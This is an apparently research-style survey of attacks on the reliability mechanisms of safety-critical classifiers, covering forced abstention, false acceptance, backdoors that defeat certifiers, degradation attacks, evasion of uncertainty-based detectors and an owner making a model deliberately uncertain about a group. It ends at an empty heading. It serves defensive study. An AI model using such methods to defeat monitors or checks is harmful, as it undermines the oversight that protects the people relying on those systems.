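# Adversarial Attacks on the Reliability Mechanisms of Safety-Critical Machine Learning Systems

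## Confidence thresholds, abstention and fallbacks

A machine learning model learns from examples and returns an answer for every input, however strange. This hardly matters in a film recommender, but in a car that has to detect pedestrians, or a program that sorts mammograms, engineers often add a *reliability mechanism*, a component that decides whether the rest of the system may use a given answer. When it blocks an answer, the system *abstains* (much of the literature says "rejects") and a *fallback* takes over: a radiologist reads the image, a simpler controller steers, or the machine stops.

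An adversarial attack on a reliability mechanism is a deliberate attempt to make the mechanism decide wrongly. The attacker can aim for *forced abstention*, where the system refuses answers it would have got right, or *false acceptance*, where the mechanism passes an answer it should have stopped. Neither requires changing the model's answer, unlike better-known attacks in which a slightly altered picture makes a classifier mistake one road sign for another.

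### A classifier that can abstain

A classifier assigns each input to one of several classes. Most neural classifiers end with a step called softmax, which turns the network's raw scores (*logits*) into one number per class, all between 0 and 1 and adding up to 1. The largest of these commonly serves as the *confidence score*, a number meant to be higher when the prediction is more likely to be right. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, write the abstain option as a rule about uncertainty, where uncertainty is 1 minus the largest class probability:

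- if the uncertainty is below a threshold τ, return the label;
- otherwise, abstain.

With τ = 0.20, the system returns a label only when its confidence is above 0.80.

A confidence threshold reflects how bad an error is judged to be relative to an abstention. Suppose a correct answer has no penalty, a wrong one has a penalty of 1 and an abstention has a fixed penalty *c*. A prediction with probability *p* of being right has an expected penalty of 1 − *p*, so returning it is better than abstaining when 1 − *p* is less than *c*. A threshold of 0.80 therefore treats one error as being as bad as five abstentions. In the doctoral thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser (2025) credits this rule to C. K. Chow, who published it in 1957. The rule is optimal only if *p* is the true probability of being right, and a neural network's softmax outputs often misestimate that probability.

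Researchers judge such a system by its coverage, selective risk and clean abstention rate. Suppose a model labels 1,000 images, 880 of them correctly. With a threshold of 0.80, the system accepts 800 images, and 40 of the accepted labels are wrong. Its *coverage*, the share of inputs on which it does not abstain, is 80%. Its *selective risk*, the error rate on the inputs it accepts, is 40 out of 800, or 5%, compared with 12% if it could not abstain. The remaining 20% of inputs is the *clean abstention rate* if nobody is attacking the system. If the threshold rises to 0.90, the system accepts only 600 images, with 10 errors among them, so selective risk drops to about 1.7% and coverage to 60%. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, regard both ends of this trade-off as useless in practice, because a system that nearly always answers makes too many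 mistakes and one that nearly always abstains answers too few inputs.

*Calibration* is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often its predictions are correct. In the example, 200 images have a confidence between 0.80 and 0.90. If their average confidence is 0.85 and the model labels 170 of them (85%) correctly, it is perfectly calibrated in that band. A model that gave the same labels with a confidence of 0.97 would be overconfident, and all 30 errors would pass the stricter threshold of 0.90. Engineers often correct overconfidence with *temperature scaling*, which divides every logit by one positive constant before the softmax step. A constant above 1 flattens the probabilities. Temperature scaling cannot change the label, because the largest logit remains the largest.

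Working products use the same idea with more than one threshold. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* describes a commercial program, Vara, that gives every examination two scores between 0 and 1. One score is used to label examinations negative and the other to label the most suspicious ones positive. A clinic might set the thresholds so that half of all examinations are labeled negative and 1% positive. The program marks the rest as "unclassified", and radiologists read them. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* simulated a comparable design in which the radiologist received both the suspicious and the uncertain cases, without being told which were which. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, software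 in routine use in German screening tagged 56.7% of 461,818 examinations as normal. Radiologists who had the software's help still sent 8,032 of the examinations it had tagged normal to a consensus conference, and 20 of those proved to be cancers, so a threshold lets some errors through even without an attack.

### Other reliability mechanisms

A softmax score can reflect doubt between classes, but it carries little information about whether the input belongs to any of them. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish *ambiguity rejection*, for inputs in a region where the model cannot separate the classes, from *novelty rejection*, for inputs unlike anything in the training data. *Out-of-distribution detectors* address novelty. Some compress and rebuild an image and measure the reconstruction error; others measure how far the network's internal activations lie from those that the training images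 produced. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, caution that novelty is only a rough proxy for error, since a model may handle an unfamiliar input well and fail on a familiar one. Lin and Dutta (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, make the same criticism from a control engineering perspective. An unusual camera image need not lead to a collision, so their monitor checks the vehicle's predicted path instead of whether the image is unusual.

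In *learned deferral*, a model learns when to pass an input to a human expert. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier together with a rejector that chooses whether the classifier or the expert answers. When all errors are equally bad, the best rejector defers whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. If the classifier is 90% likely to be right about a chest X-ray and the radiologist 95%, it defers; if the figures are 60% and 50%, it leaves the case to the classifier. A confidence threshold of 0.80 would do the opposite in both cases. The expert may also have information that the model lacks, such as the patient's history, and the rejector has to estimate when that information matters without access to it.

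A *certifier* is an algorithm for proving that no small change to an input would change the model's prediction. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) describes the common kind, which starts from the set of all permitted changes and works out, layer by layer, how far each of the network's values could move. For example, if the score of the predicted class cannot fall below 2.1 and no other score can rise above 1.7, no permitted change can alter the label, and the certifier issues a certificate. Developers can run a certifier offline, to estimate how robust a model is before release, or online, so that the system abstains on any input without a certificate. Exact proofs take too much computation for large networks, so practical certifiers use loose bounds and sometimes fail to certify a stable prediction. A certificate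 shows that a prediction is stable, but the prediction may still be wrong.

*Conformal prediction sets* replace the single answer with a set of candidates. For each example in a held-out, labelled calibration set, the method scores how badly the true answer fits the model's output. It then uses those scores to decide which candidates to include for a new input. Rabanser gives the guarantee that the set contains the true answer with probability at least 1 − α, where α is an error rate the user picks in advance. This probability is also called "coverage", but it is different from the share of accepted inputs. The guarantee depends on exchangeability, roughly the assumption that the calibration examples and the new input come from the same source, in no particular order. A set can meet the guarantee and still be too large to be useful, as when the set for a tumour is "benign or malignant". Designers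 therefore often limit the set's size and have the system abstain when the set exceeds that limit.

*Runtime monitor*, the widest of these terms, covers any component that observes a system in operation, checks whether a safety property still holds and triggers a correction if it does not. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, give the example of a factory robot that must not hit anyone, where the monitor need only compare the braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle, measured by a laser sensor. Monitoring is harder with cameras, because no simple rule over pixels defines a pedestrian. Vision monitors therefore look for indirect signs of error, such as a detected object that flickers in and out between video frames, or an outline that disagrees with a second sensor. They may also check the operating conditions.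 Dario and colleagues, who work on detecting runways from an approaching aircraft, include monitors that check whether the weather, position and image are within the system's design limits. A monitor can also fail by being overcautious. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) states that a monitor should raise safety without reducing availability, which means intervening only when it has to.

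### What happens after abstention

The most familiar fallback is to hand the decision to a person. Rabanser's examples are a radiologist who reviews an uncertain scan and an analyst who decides a borderline loan application. Both have time to think, but a driver who must take back control of a car in traffic has much less. Ferreira and colleagues consider this handover hazardous when the driver must react quickly.

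A simpler fallback model or controller can respond at once. The standard arrangement is the *Simplex architecture*, which engineers devised for trying out new controllers on dangerous equipment. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a high-performance controller that nobody can fully trust, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains that the two controllers should differ in kind because copies of one design tend to share its faults. A safe controller is hard to find for systems that steer by camera. Ferreira and colleagues point out that most such systems have no simple substitute for the neural network that interprets the scene.

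The remaining option is to stop. Emergency braking is sensible for a warehouse robot but may be dangerous on a motorway, so a "safe stop" may not be safe. Some systems have less drastic options. For example, a car can slow down in fog or switch to a backup sensor when a camera breaks. Researchers have also tried choosing the fallback at runtime. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) reviews AESOP, a framework for robots that compares the current situation with earlier experience and then uses a large language model to select a response. Fallbacks were presumably designed for occasional use, but an attacker who can trigger one at will controls how often the system depends on it.

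### How an attacker gets in

An *adversarial perturbation* is a small, deliberate change to an input that changes the model's output. Researchers usually limit how far the altered input may differ from the original, for instance by setting a maximum change per pixel, and then search within that limit for the most damaging change. The change can also be physical. Ferreira and colleagues mention a model that mistook black lines painted on a road for lane markings.

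*Data poisoning* happens earlier, when the attacker slips harmful examples into the training data. This is plausible when developers collect that data from users or the open web. A *backdoor* is a hidden response that the attacker plants in the model, often through poisoning. It is activated only by a particular *trigger*, such as a small pattern of pixels, a sticker on a traffic sign or a certain pair of glasses. The buyer finds nothing wrong when testing the model on clean data, because the trigger never appears there. Lorenz and colleagues note that an attacker may not need access to the buyer's data, because many companies buy trained models from a supplier.

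Textbook accounts of all these methods end with a wrong label. The methods work just as well on a confidence score.

### The same label on the other side of 0.80

Suppose a three-class model abstains when its highest probability is below 0.80. For some input, it gives the correct class a probability of 0.86 and the other two 0.09 and 0.05, so the system returns the label. In a forced abstention attack, an attacker alters the input so that the probabilities become 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10. The correct class still leads by a wide margin, but 0.74 is below the threshold, so the system abstains. The distortion is modest, equivalent to two decimal places to temperature scaling with a constant of about 1.45.

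Suppose the model gets an input wrong with a confidence of 0.62, which is low enough that the system would abstain. In a false acceptance attack, the attacker raises the confidence to 0.83, and the system acts on the wrong prediction. The attacker has to find an input that the model already gets wrong, but does not have to cause the error.

Rabanser and colleagues observe that an audit based on accuracy will not detect this kind of manipulation, because neither attack changes a label. The 1,000 images from the earlier example show how the other measures respond.

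| Situation | Correct labels, all 1,000 images | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88% | 80% | 5.0% |
| 100 correct predictions pushed below 0.80 | 88% | 70% | 5.7% |
| 50 wrong predictions pushed above 0.80 | 88% | 85% | 10.6% |

False acceptance doubles the selective risk while increasing coverage, so an operator who watches only the abstention rate would mistake the attack for an improvement. Abstentions are easy to count, but measuring selective risk requires the true answers, which a system in operation seldom has until later, if at all.

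## How researchers and standards bodies have classified these attacks

Computer security has long separated *integrity*, meaning that outputs are correct and untampered with, from *availability*, meaning that a service works when people need it. Among attacks on reliability mechanisms, false acceptance roughly corresponds to a breach of integrity and forced abstention to a breach of availability. The match is imperfect partly because the researchers who applied the two terms to machine learning were thinking of spam filters and intrusion detectors, which either block something or let it through.

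### Integrity and availability attacks on filters

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, took as their example an intrusion detection system, a program that labels network events as normal or as intrusions. They described an attack on such a system along three axes:

- *Influence.* A causative attack changes the training data. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and looks for weaknesses in the finished model, for instance by probing it.
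- *Specificity.* A targeted attack concerns one input or a small set. An indiscriminate attack has a looser goal, such as getting any intrusion at all past the detector. Many attacks lie somewhere in between.
- *Security violation.* An integrity attack gets intrusions labelled as normal. An availability attack causes so many errors, both missed intrusions and false alarms, that the system becomes effectively unusable.

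The attacker's real aim in an availability attack may be to make the administrators give up and switch the detector off.

Four years later, in *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) tied availability more closely to denial of service, "usually" through *false positives*, harmless inputs that the filter blocks. They imagined a merchant who wants an intrusion filter to block customers on their way to a competitor's web shop. In another example, an attacker sends emails that mix spam with ordinary words. A spam filter trained on these emails associates the ordinary words with spam and starts to block legitimate mail.

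Forced abstention fits neither version well, because the classifier makes no error. Only the word "usually" in the 2010 definition allows for a denial of service without false positives.

SpamBayes, the spam filter in Barreno and colleagues' experiments, has a third label, "unsure", which they deliberately left to future work. They reasoned that most systems make one basic distinction, in this case between mail the user sees and mail the user never sees, and that "unsure" mail belongs with the mail the user sees. This is sensible for email, where an unsure message takes the reader a few seconds to check, but less so for a car or a hospital, where the third label triggers a fallback.

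They also found few attacks that harmed the availability of a learning component without touching its training data. They reasoned that an attacker with no influence over training usually has easier ways to cause a denial of service. They did describe one hypothetical attack, on spam filters that run slow image analysis on messages containing pictures. An attacker could delay everyone's mail by sending many such messages. Later attacks on fallbacks would similarly use inputs chosen to trigger slow processing.

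### The allergy attack

Computer worms spread faster than people can write rules against them, so researchers in the early 2000s built *automatic signature generation* systems. These systems watch network traffic, pick out suspicious packets and extract a *signature*, often a sequence of bytes that the packets share. A filter at the edge of the network then drops any traffic that matches. Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, showed how an attacker can use an *allergy attack* to induce the system to generate signatures that match normal traffic, so that the filter blocks legitimate users.

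They worked out the attack on Autograph, one of the few such systems they could obtain, and analysed the algorithms of eight others. Autograph treats a machine as a likely worm carrier if it keeps making failed connections. The attacker's machines first send connection requests with a combination of settings that never occurs in normal traffic. Most networks drop these requests, Autograph counts them as failures, and after very few packets it classifies the machines as scanners. The machines then connect normally and send, for example, the exact request a browser would send for a web page. Autograph extracts a signature from that request, and the filter blocks everyone who asks for the page. The attacker can block a whole website this way or only selected pages.

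The natural defence is to compare each new signature with a store of normal traffic and discard it if it matches. Chung and Mok thought this impractical because of the memory and time it takes. In an experiment they cite, generating signatures with a store of five days' web traffic took "under ten minutes" even for a fairly small pool of suspicious packets, which is a long time when a worm is spreading. Autograph can blacklist blocks of content seen in normal traffic, but an attacker can evade the blacklist by cutting the request at other points, so that a fragment straddles two blacklisted blocks and is contained in neither. In a follow-up paper, Chung and Mok (2007) described two more advanced attacks that no check against stored traffic can stop if the normal traffic has certain common characteristics. Human review of every signature would sacrifice the speed that automation was meant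 to provide, and they expected administrators to switch off any system that required it.

Barreno and colleagues later classified the allergy attack as a causative availability attack. As this report uses the terms, it is related to forced abstention but not an instance of it, because the filter gives a definite but wrong verdict on legitimate traffic instead of withholding a correct one. In both attacks, a protective component shuts off the service, so the attacker does not have to break it.

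### Detectors as obstacles

For neural networks, researchers first studied integrity attacks on protective components. Altered inputs that cause a wrong label often leave the model less certain than ordinary inputs do, so researchers tried to detect them with uncertainty estimates. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, describe one such detector and a later attack on it. The detector ran an image classifier many times with random parts of the network switched off, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout, and used the variance of the answers to decide whether to reject the image. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, it identified 96% of the adversarial examples and wrongly rejected 1% of the clean images. Other researchers then got past it 98% of the time by searching for changes that produced a wrong label and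 also kept the variance on the accepted side of the threshold, although the changes had to be notably large.

Researchers call this kind of attack *adaptive* because the attacker knows the defence and plans around it. The attacker wants the system to output a wrong label and must get past the detector to achieve this. A successful attack causes both the error and its false acceptance, so the attack fails if the system abstains. Researchers who framed attacks this way had little reason to ask whether an attacker might want the system to abstain.

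### Fallbacks, readers and owners

Lorenz and colleagues describe an attacker who supplies the model or poisons its training data to plant a backdoor. The backdoor's trigger makes certification fail, so the system abstains. In one example, an app store's malware scanner sends every uncertified app to human reviewers. An attacker who hides the trigger in a software library that many apps use could overwhelm the reviewers and delay new releases and updates. In the other example, the trigger is a sticker on a traffic sign, which makes each passing car with the compromised model hand control to its driver.

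The harm from forced abstention depends on the system's fallback. If the system falls back on a simpler model, hand-written rules or a fixed answer, it keeps running but answers less accurately, which Lorenz and colleagues count as a loss of integrity. If it stops, refuses or waits for a person, it loses availability. The same attack can therefore breach either property, depending on which fallback the engineer chose, perhaps without considering attackers. This is one reason forced abstention cannot simply be equated with an availability attack.

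Ledda and colleagues describe attacks that manipulate a model's uncertainty estimate, whether or not its prediction is right, to mislead the person or software module that reads the estimate. An *underconfidence attack* raises the uncertainty. A doctor who uses the estimate to decide which tumour outlines need a closer look would then spend time on cases that did not need it, and might come to disregard the system altogether. An *overconfidence attack* lowers the uncertainty. In their example, a police crowd-counting tool might undercount people in poor light but report high certainty, leading officers to trust the wrong number. Ledda and colleagues classify underconfidence attacks as a threat to availability and overconfidence attacks as a threat to integrity, but their experiments include only overconfidence attacks.

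Attacks on uncertainty estimates are also hard to define because, unlike a predicted label, an uncertainty estimate has no true value to compare it with. Ledda and colleagues therefore define success statistically. Uncertainty should be higher where errors are more likely, and the attacker tries to destroy that relationship. Under this definition, a single case can prove very little, since an estimate of 40% on a correct prediction may result from an attack or from a difficult image.

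In the scenario Rabanser and colleagues describe, the attacker owns the model. A lender that wants to turn away a certain group trains its model to be unsure about members of that group. The lender then marks these applicants as "uncertain" and puts them through a convoluted review or demanding requirements until many drop out, because refusing them outright might attract a regulator's attention. The model's labels remain accurate, so the model stays useful to the lender.

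The older vocabulary fits this scenario less well than it fits the others. From the lender's point of view, the system is available and nobody has tampered with it, but applicants are denied a service and the regulator is deceived. Barreno and colleagues had modelled an attack as a game in which the defender chooses the learning algorithm and the attacker manipulates the data. Here the attacker chooses the algorithm, so there is no defender until an outside auditor examines the system.

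### The claims to be first

Lorenz and colleagues make the most sweeping claim, saying they show "for the first time" that an adversary can deliberately trigger a fallback. The general worry is much older. Chung and Mok quote *Automated Worm Fingerprinting*, a 2004 paper on worm detection in which Singh and colleagues warned of attackers "purposely trying to trigger a worm defense". Chung and Mok also found brief mentions in two other papers, and their own contribution in 2006 was to work out the attack against a real system. They acknowledged that the 2006 taxonomy had anticipated it in theory.

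Still, dropping a packet is different from falling back when a prediction is doubtful, and none of the worm defences used a neural network with a certifier. The claim holds up better for systems that do. Lorenz and colleagues discuss two earlier attacks on certifiers, both concerning *randomized smoothing*, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and derives a probabilistic guarantee from the votes. In one, Mehra and colleagues poisoned the training data to shrink the certified radius, the size of change that a certificate covers, for a chosen class. A system that requires a minimum radius would presumably abstain more often under that attack too. Attacks that weaken certificates therefore existed before Lorenz and colleagues first released their work in 2021 (it was published in 2023). Their work was new in treating abstention as the attacker's goal and tracing its consequences for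 the rest of the system.

Galil and El-Yaniv's *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021) presented an attack that leaves a network's predicted labels unchanged but makes it more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Ledda and colleagues therefore go too far in stating that previous work had manipulated uncertainty only to get wrong predictions past a detector. They also make the more modest claim that theirs is the first extensive comparison of widely used uncertainty methods under attacks that target uncertainty, and the 2021 paper does not obviously contradict it.

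Rabanser and colleagues claim to be the first to point out that an institution can misuse cautious prediction to justify discrimination or other malicious behaviour. This is the narrowest of the claims and the easiest to accept, since every attacker in the earlier work is someone other than the operator. They cite Lorenz and colleagues and describe the external threat in that work as complementary to the internal threat in their own.

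### Official texts

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning as voluntary guidance. The 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An index lists the attacks by the property they violate. For predictive systems, which include classifiers, the entries under availability are model poisoning, data poisoning, clean-label poisoning (in which the harmful examples carry correct labels) and energy-latency attacks, which increase a model's power use or response time. The entries under integrity include evasion, backdoors and targeted poisoning.

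The index of NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) has no entry for abstention, rejection or fallback, though it may still change, since a June 2025 note attached to the report records an error on the page where the index begins. The taxonomy may still cover these attacks. In slides presenting the taxonomy, Vassilev defines an availability breakdown as a disruption of timely and reliable access to the model. Forced abstention fits that definition well, and the backdoors of Lorenz and colleagues could be classed as data or model poisoning.

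An underconfidence attack that alters only the input is harder to classify. The index lists evasion, the usual term for attacks through altered inputs, under integrity. Energy-latency is the only availability entry for predictive systems that does not involve poisoning. False acceptance poses a similar problem. The slides define an integrity violation as an attack that causes incorrect model output. An attack that just raises the confidence of a label that was already wrong meets this definition only if the confidence score is part of the output.

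Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. It names redundancy, such as backup and fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve robustness. A separate paragraph requires these systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance, and lists what technical measures must address where appropriate: data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples or model evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

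The article thus treats a fail-safe plan only as a remedy, not as something an attacker might want to trigger, and it does not mention abstention. The general duty probably covers forced abstention, because an attack that makes a car keep handing control back to its driver alters the car's performance. The specific list is less helpful because it describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to make the model make a mistake, and a system that abstains may not have made one. The phrase "unauthorised third parties" also excludes the dishonest lender, so other rules, such as those against discrimination, would have to cover that case.

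### One class or several

| Attack | Attacker | Moment of attack | Direction | Property harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy attack (Chung and Mok) | Outsider who sends traffic | While the defence learns its signatures | Neither; closest to forced abstention | Availability |
| Adaptive attack on a detector (recounted by Ledda and colleagues) | Outsider who knows the detector | In operation | False acceptance | Integrity |
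| Backdoor against a certifier (Lorenz and colleagues) | Model supplier or data poisoner | In training, then in operation through the trigger | Forced abstention | Availability or integrity, depending on the fallback |
| Underconfidence attack (Ledda and colleagues) | Anyone able to alter inputs | In operation | Forced abstention | Availability |
| Overconfidence attack (Ledda and colleagues) | Anyone able to alter inputs | In operation | False acceptance | Integrity |
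| Deliberate uncertainty (Rabanser and colleagues) | The model's owner | In training | Forced abstention | The applicant's access to the service, and fair treatment |

The main reason to treat these attacks as one class is that the two directions share a threshold. If an operator responds to overconfidence attacks by raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90, a correct prediction with a confidence of 0.92 goes from 0.12 above the threshold to 0.02 above it, so a much smaller disturbance will force an abstention. Lowering the threshold has the opposite effect. Someone who studies only one direction can easily propose a fix that worsens the other. Defences designed to prevent wrong labels may also fail against these attacks. Lorenz and colleagues tried three defences designed for ordinary backdoors, and none reliably detected or removed the backdoors they had built.

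Attacks on abstention could formally be classified as misclassification attacks, without a new attack category. A three-class model with an abstain option is formally a four-class model, forced abstention is a misclassification into the fourth class, and false acceptance is a failure to use that class when the model should. However, no input truly belongs to the class "abstain", because whether the system should abstain depends on how harmful an error would be and on what the fallback would do instead. For example, referring an image to a radiologist may be right when one is free but wrong when the queue is three weeks long.

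The boundaries of the class are also unclear. Rabanser and colleagues note that ordinary backdoors often produce wrong labels with high confidence. Such a backdoor would pass a confidence threshold even if the attacker knew nothing about confidence thresholds, and it seems arbitrary to classify the backdoor as an attack on the threshold only when the attacker had the threshold in mind.

A more practical objection is that an engineer choosing a defence learns more from who the attacker is and when they attack, which the older taxonomies already record, than from the fact that a reliability mechanism is the target. An auditor can look for the dishonest lender's manipulation in the model's calibration, but an audit before deployment will not stop someone who alters images afterwards, and vetting training data does not help when the owner is the attacker. The common label is more useful in testing,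 where it is a reason to measure coverage and selective risk under attack along with accuracy.

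## What can be proved about abstention under attack

Lorenz and colleagues express in two formulas how the harm from forced abstention depends on the fallback. For an abstention rate *a*,

- total utility = (1 − *a*) × model utility + *a* × fallback utility;
- total cost = model cost + *a* × fallback cost.

Utility measures the average quality of the outputs, such as their accuracy. Cost is the average time, money or computing power used per input. The model runs on every input, so when the system abstains, the fallback's cost is added to the model's.

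### Averages and queues

Suppose the model has a utility of 0.98 and takes 10 milliseconds per input, while the fallback takes 5 seconds. The table compares a poor fallback, with a utility of 0.80, and a good one, with 0.99.

| Abstention rate | Total utility, poor fallback | Total utility, good fallback | Mean time per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.971 | 0.981 | 0.26 s |
| 6% | 0.969 | 0.981 | 0.31 s |
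| 50% | 0.890 | 0.985 | 2.51 s |
| 95% | 0.809 | 0.990 | 4.76 s |

Lorenz and colleagues assume that the model is much better than the fallback, so utility always falls as abstentions increase. If the fallback is a radiologist who reads scans better than the model does, utility rises slightly under attack, and the only harm is the extra time and money spent on human review. They estimate that a person takes roughly 1,000 times as long as a model to classify an input, and an hour of human work is also more expensive than an hour of machine time.

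The worked figures treat the two utilities as constants, but in practice they change with the abstention rate because the attacker chooses which inputs go to the fallback. If the attacker forces abstention on easy inputs, the model keeps the hard ones and its average utility falls. The fallback receives easier inputs and may do better than 0.80. The figure of 0.809 is therefore an estimate.

An average also doesn't show when a fallback runs out of capacity, which an attacker may be able to cause with few inputs. In an invented example, a service handles 10,000 cases an hour and has a clean abstention rate of 5%, so 500 cases an hour go to reviewers, who can take 600. An attacker submits additional inputs that trigger an abstention 96% of the time, close to the 0.961 success rate that researchers measured in one test of a complete system. About 105 such inputs an hour would use up the reviewers'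 spare capacity. They would make up 1% of the traffic and raise the overall abstention rate to just under 6%, adding only 0.05 seconds to the mean time in the table. With 200 such inputs an hour, the backlog would grow by 92 cases an hour, reaching 736 by the end of an eight-hour shift.

To notice the attack, the operator could run a *sequential likelihood-ratio test*. After each case, the test compares how probable the pattern of abstentions so far would be at an attacked rate *q* and at the clean rate *p*. It raises an alarm once the pattern is 1,000 times as probable at the attacked rate. On average this takes about ln(1000)/*D* cases, where ln is the natural logarithm and *D* is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average amount of evidence that one case provides for telling the two rates apart:

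*D* = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

For a rise from 5% to 6%, *D* is about 0.00099 and the test needs about 7,000 cases, or 42 minutes at 10,000 cases an hour. For a rise to 96%, *D* is about 2.7 and three cases are enough. The operator would see a rate of 96% only after separating the attacker's inputs from everyone else's, for instance by counting abstentions per customer account. However, an attacker can open more accounts.

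This calculation assumes that cases are independent, so one abstention does not make the next more likely. Real abstentions tend to come in clusters. An hour of fog would make a fleet of cars abstain far more often than usual and would cause a false alarm. The operator also does not know when an attack will begin, so they have to keep restarting the test, which produces more false alarms than a single run would. Raising the required ratio to 1,000,000 reduces the false alarms but doubles the delay.

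### Degradation attacks on certified networks

A sound certifier never certifies an unstable prediction, even under attack. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) considers a system that runs such a certifier on each input and abstains when the check fails. The paper proves that if the check passes and the attacker's change was no larger than the certified radius, the label is the same as it would have been for the original input. This is because the certificate covers every point within that radius of the received input, including the original. The guarantee does not apply to larger changes, which may well include a large sticker on a traffic sign.

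When the check fails, the model's output has no guarantee, and Mangal and colleagues note in a footnote that an attacker can exploit this to make the model less useful. Some of them had already described this method, which they call a *degradation attack*, in *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). The paper shows that every defence of this kind needlessly rejects some inputs whose labels no permitted change could alter.

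A one-dimensional example shows why. Suppose each input is a point on a line, and the classifier labels points to the right of 0 "benign" and points to the left "malignant". The certifier checks a radius of 0.10, which is also the largest change the attacker can make. It certifies an input at 0.15, since all points between 0.05 and 0.25 have the same label. If the attacker moves that input to 0.06, the certifier checks the points from −0.04 to 0.16. This range crosses the boundary, so the certifier issues no certificate and the system abstains. The label at 0.06 is still "benign", and the attacker could not have changed it, because they could move the input no further left than 0.05. But the certifier has no record of where the input started, and an input at 0.06 could have started at −0.04, where the label is "malignant".

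An input is immune only if it is still more than 0.10 from the boundary after the attacker moves it by 0.10, so it must start more than 0.20 away, twice the certified radius. Inputs between 0.10 and 0.20 from the boundary are vulnerable because they are certified in normal operation but can lose that certification under attack.

The same holds for images with thousands of pixels. Let ε be the radius. If all points within 2ε of the original have the same label, then wherever the attacker moves the input, all points within ε of the new position have that label too, and an exact certifier will pass it. If some point within 2ε has a different label, the attacker can move the input halfway towards that point, and the check fails. Improving the certifier therefore doesn't remove the problem. Leino and colleagues stress that it affects even *complete* certifiers, which always find a certificate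 where one exists. Practical certifiers sometimes miss one, which widens the band of vulnerable inputs.

Leino and colleagues also ran degradation attacks against state-of-the-art certified networks, and the attacks were effective. Given the geometry, one remedy is to train the network to keep inputs more than 2ε from the boundary while still checking a radius of ε in operation. Developers can measure exposure to these attacks in advance by certifying a test set at both radii. If 90% of the test inputs pass at ε and 60% at 2ε, an attacker could make a system with an exact certifier abstain on the 30% that pass only at ε.

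*Verified robust accuracy*, the usual measure of a certified network, does not capture this exposure. It is the share of inputs that the model labels correctly and for which the certifier can prove the label stable. Mangal and colleagues prove that no attack within the radius can push the model's accuracy below this share, provided that inputs from different classes are at least 2ε apart and that small changes do not alter the true answer. The bound applies to the model's labels, not to a system that withholds some of them. Suppose that every input lies at 0.15 or −0.15 and that the model labels all of them correctly. The verified robust accuracy is 100%, and the model on its own would label every attacked input correctly. With the check in operation, the attacker can make the system abstain on all of them. The two classes are 0.30 apart, well over the required 0.20, but for both to be immune,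 the gap would have to exceed 0.40, with the boundary in the middle.

Lorenz and colleagues explain that certifying a model once, before release, gives an estimate that holds only if later inputs come from the same source as the test data. A backdoor trigger breaks that assumption, and conformal guarantees have a comparable weakness. Because such estimates can fail, the system also needs a check in operation, but that check creates the abstentions that the attacker wants. *Position* (2025) lists *detection without distinction* among the gaps in certification research, and the phrase also describes a failed check, since the operator learns that there is no certificate but not whether anyone tampered with the input.

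### The price in clean performance

Keeping inputs far from the boundary may reduce accuracy when nobody is attacking. Many researchers believe robustness always reduces it. They often cite Tsipras and colleagues, who proved in 2019 that for certain tasks any classifier with high accuracy on unaltered inputs must do badly under attack.

Mangal and colleagues object that this proof, by Tsipras and colleagues, assumes overlapping classes. Under this assumption, two natural inputs can be almost identical and still have different true labels. A small change can then turn an input into a valid example of the other class, and it is unclear why a classifier should resist that change. If the classes are at least 2ε apart, one classifier can be fully accurate and fully robust at radius ε. Mangal and colleagues cite measurements showing that standard image datasets meet this condition.

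They also cite a 2023 proof by Leino that for such data there is always a function that can be checked exactly by a certifier that needs very little computation. That certifier uses the *Lipschitz constant*, a limit on how fast a network's outputs can change as its input changes. If the winning class leads by 0.6 and the lead can shrink by at most 3 for each unit of distance, no input change smaller than 0.2 can change the label. Developers can work out the constant before release, so the check takes almost no time. Mangal and colleagues consider most other certifiers too slow to run on every input. Leino proved only that a suitable function exists. A network may be unable to learn it in practice, and approximating it takes a larger network than robustness alone would.

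The objection is less conclusive for abstention than it seems. If two classes are more than 2ε but less than 4ε apart, accuracy and robustness are compatible, but no placement of the boundary makes inputs on both sides immune to degradation. The designer can protect one class by leaving the other more exposed. In cancer screening, for example, it might make sense to move the boundary away from the malignant cases, so that an attacker who wants to create extra work for radiologists has to use benign cases.

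### Detecting an attack is nearly as hard as resisting it

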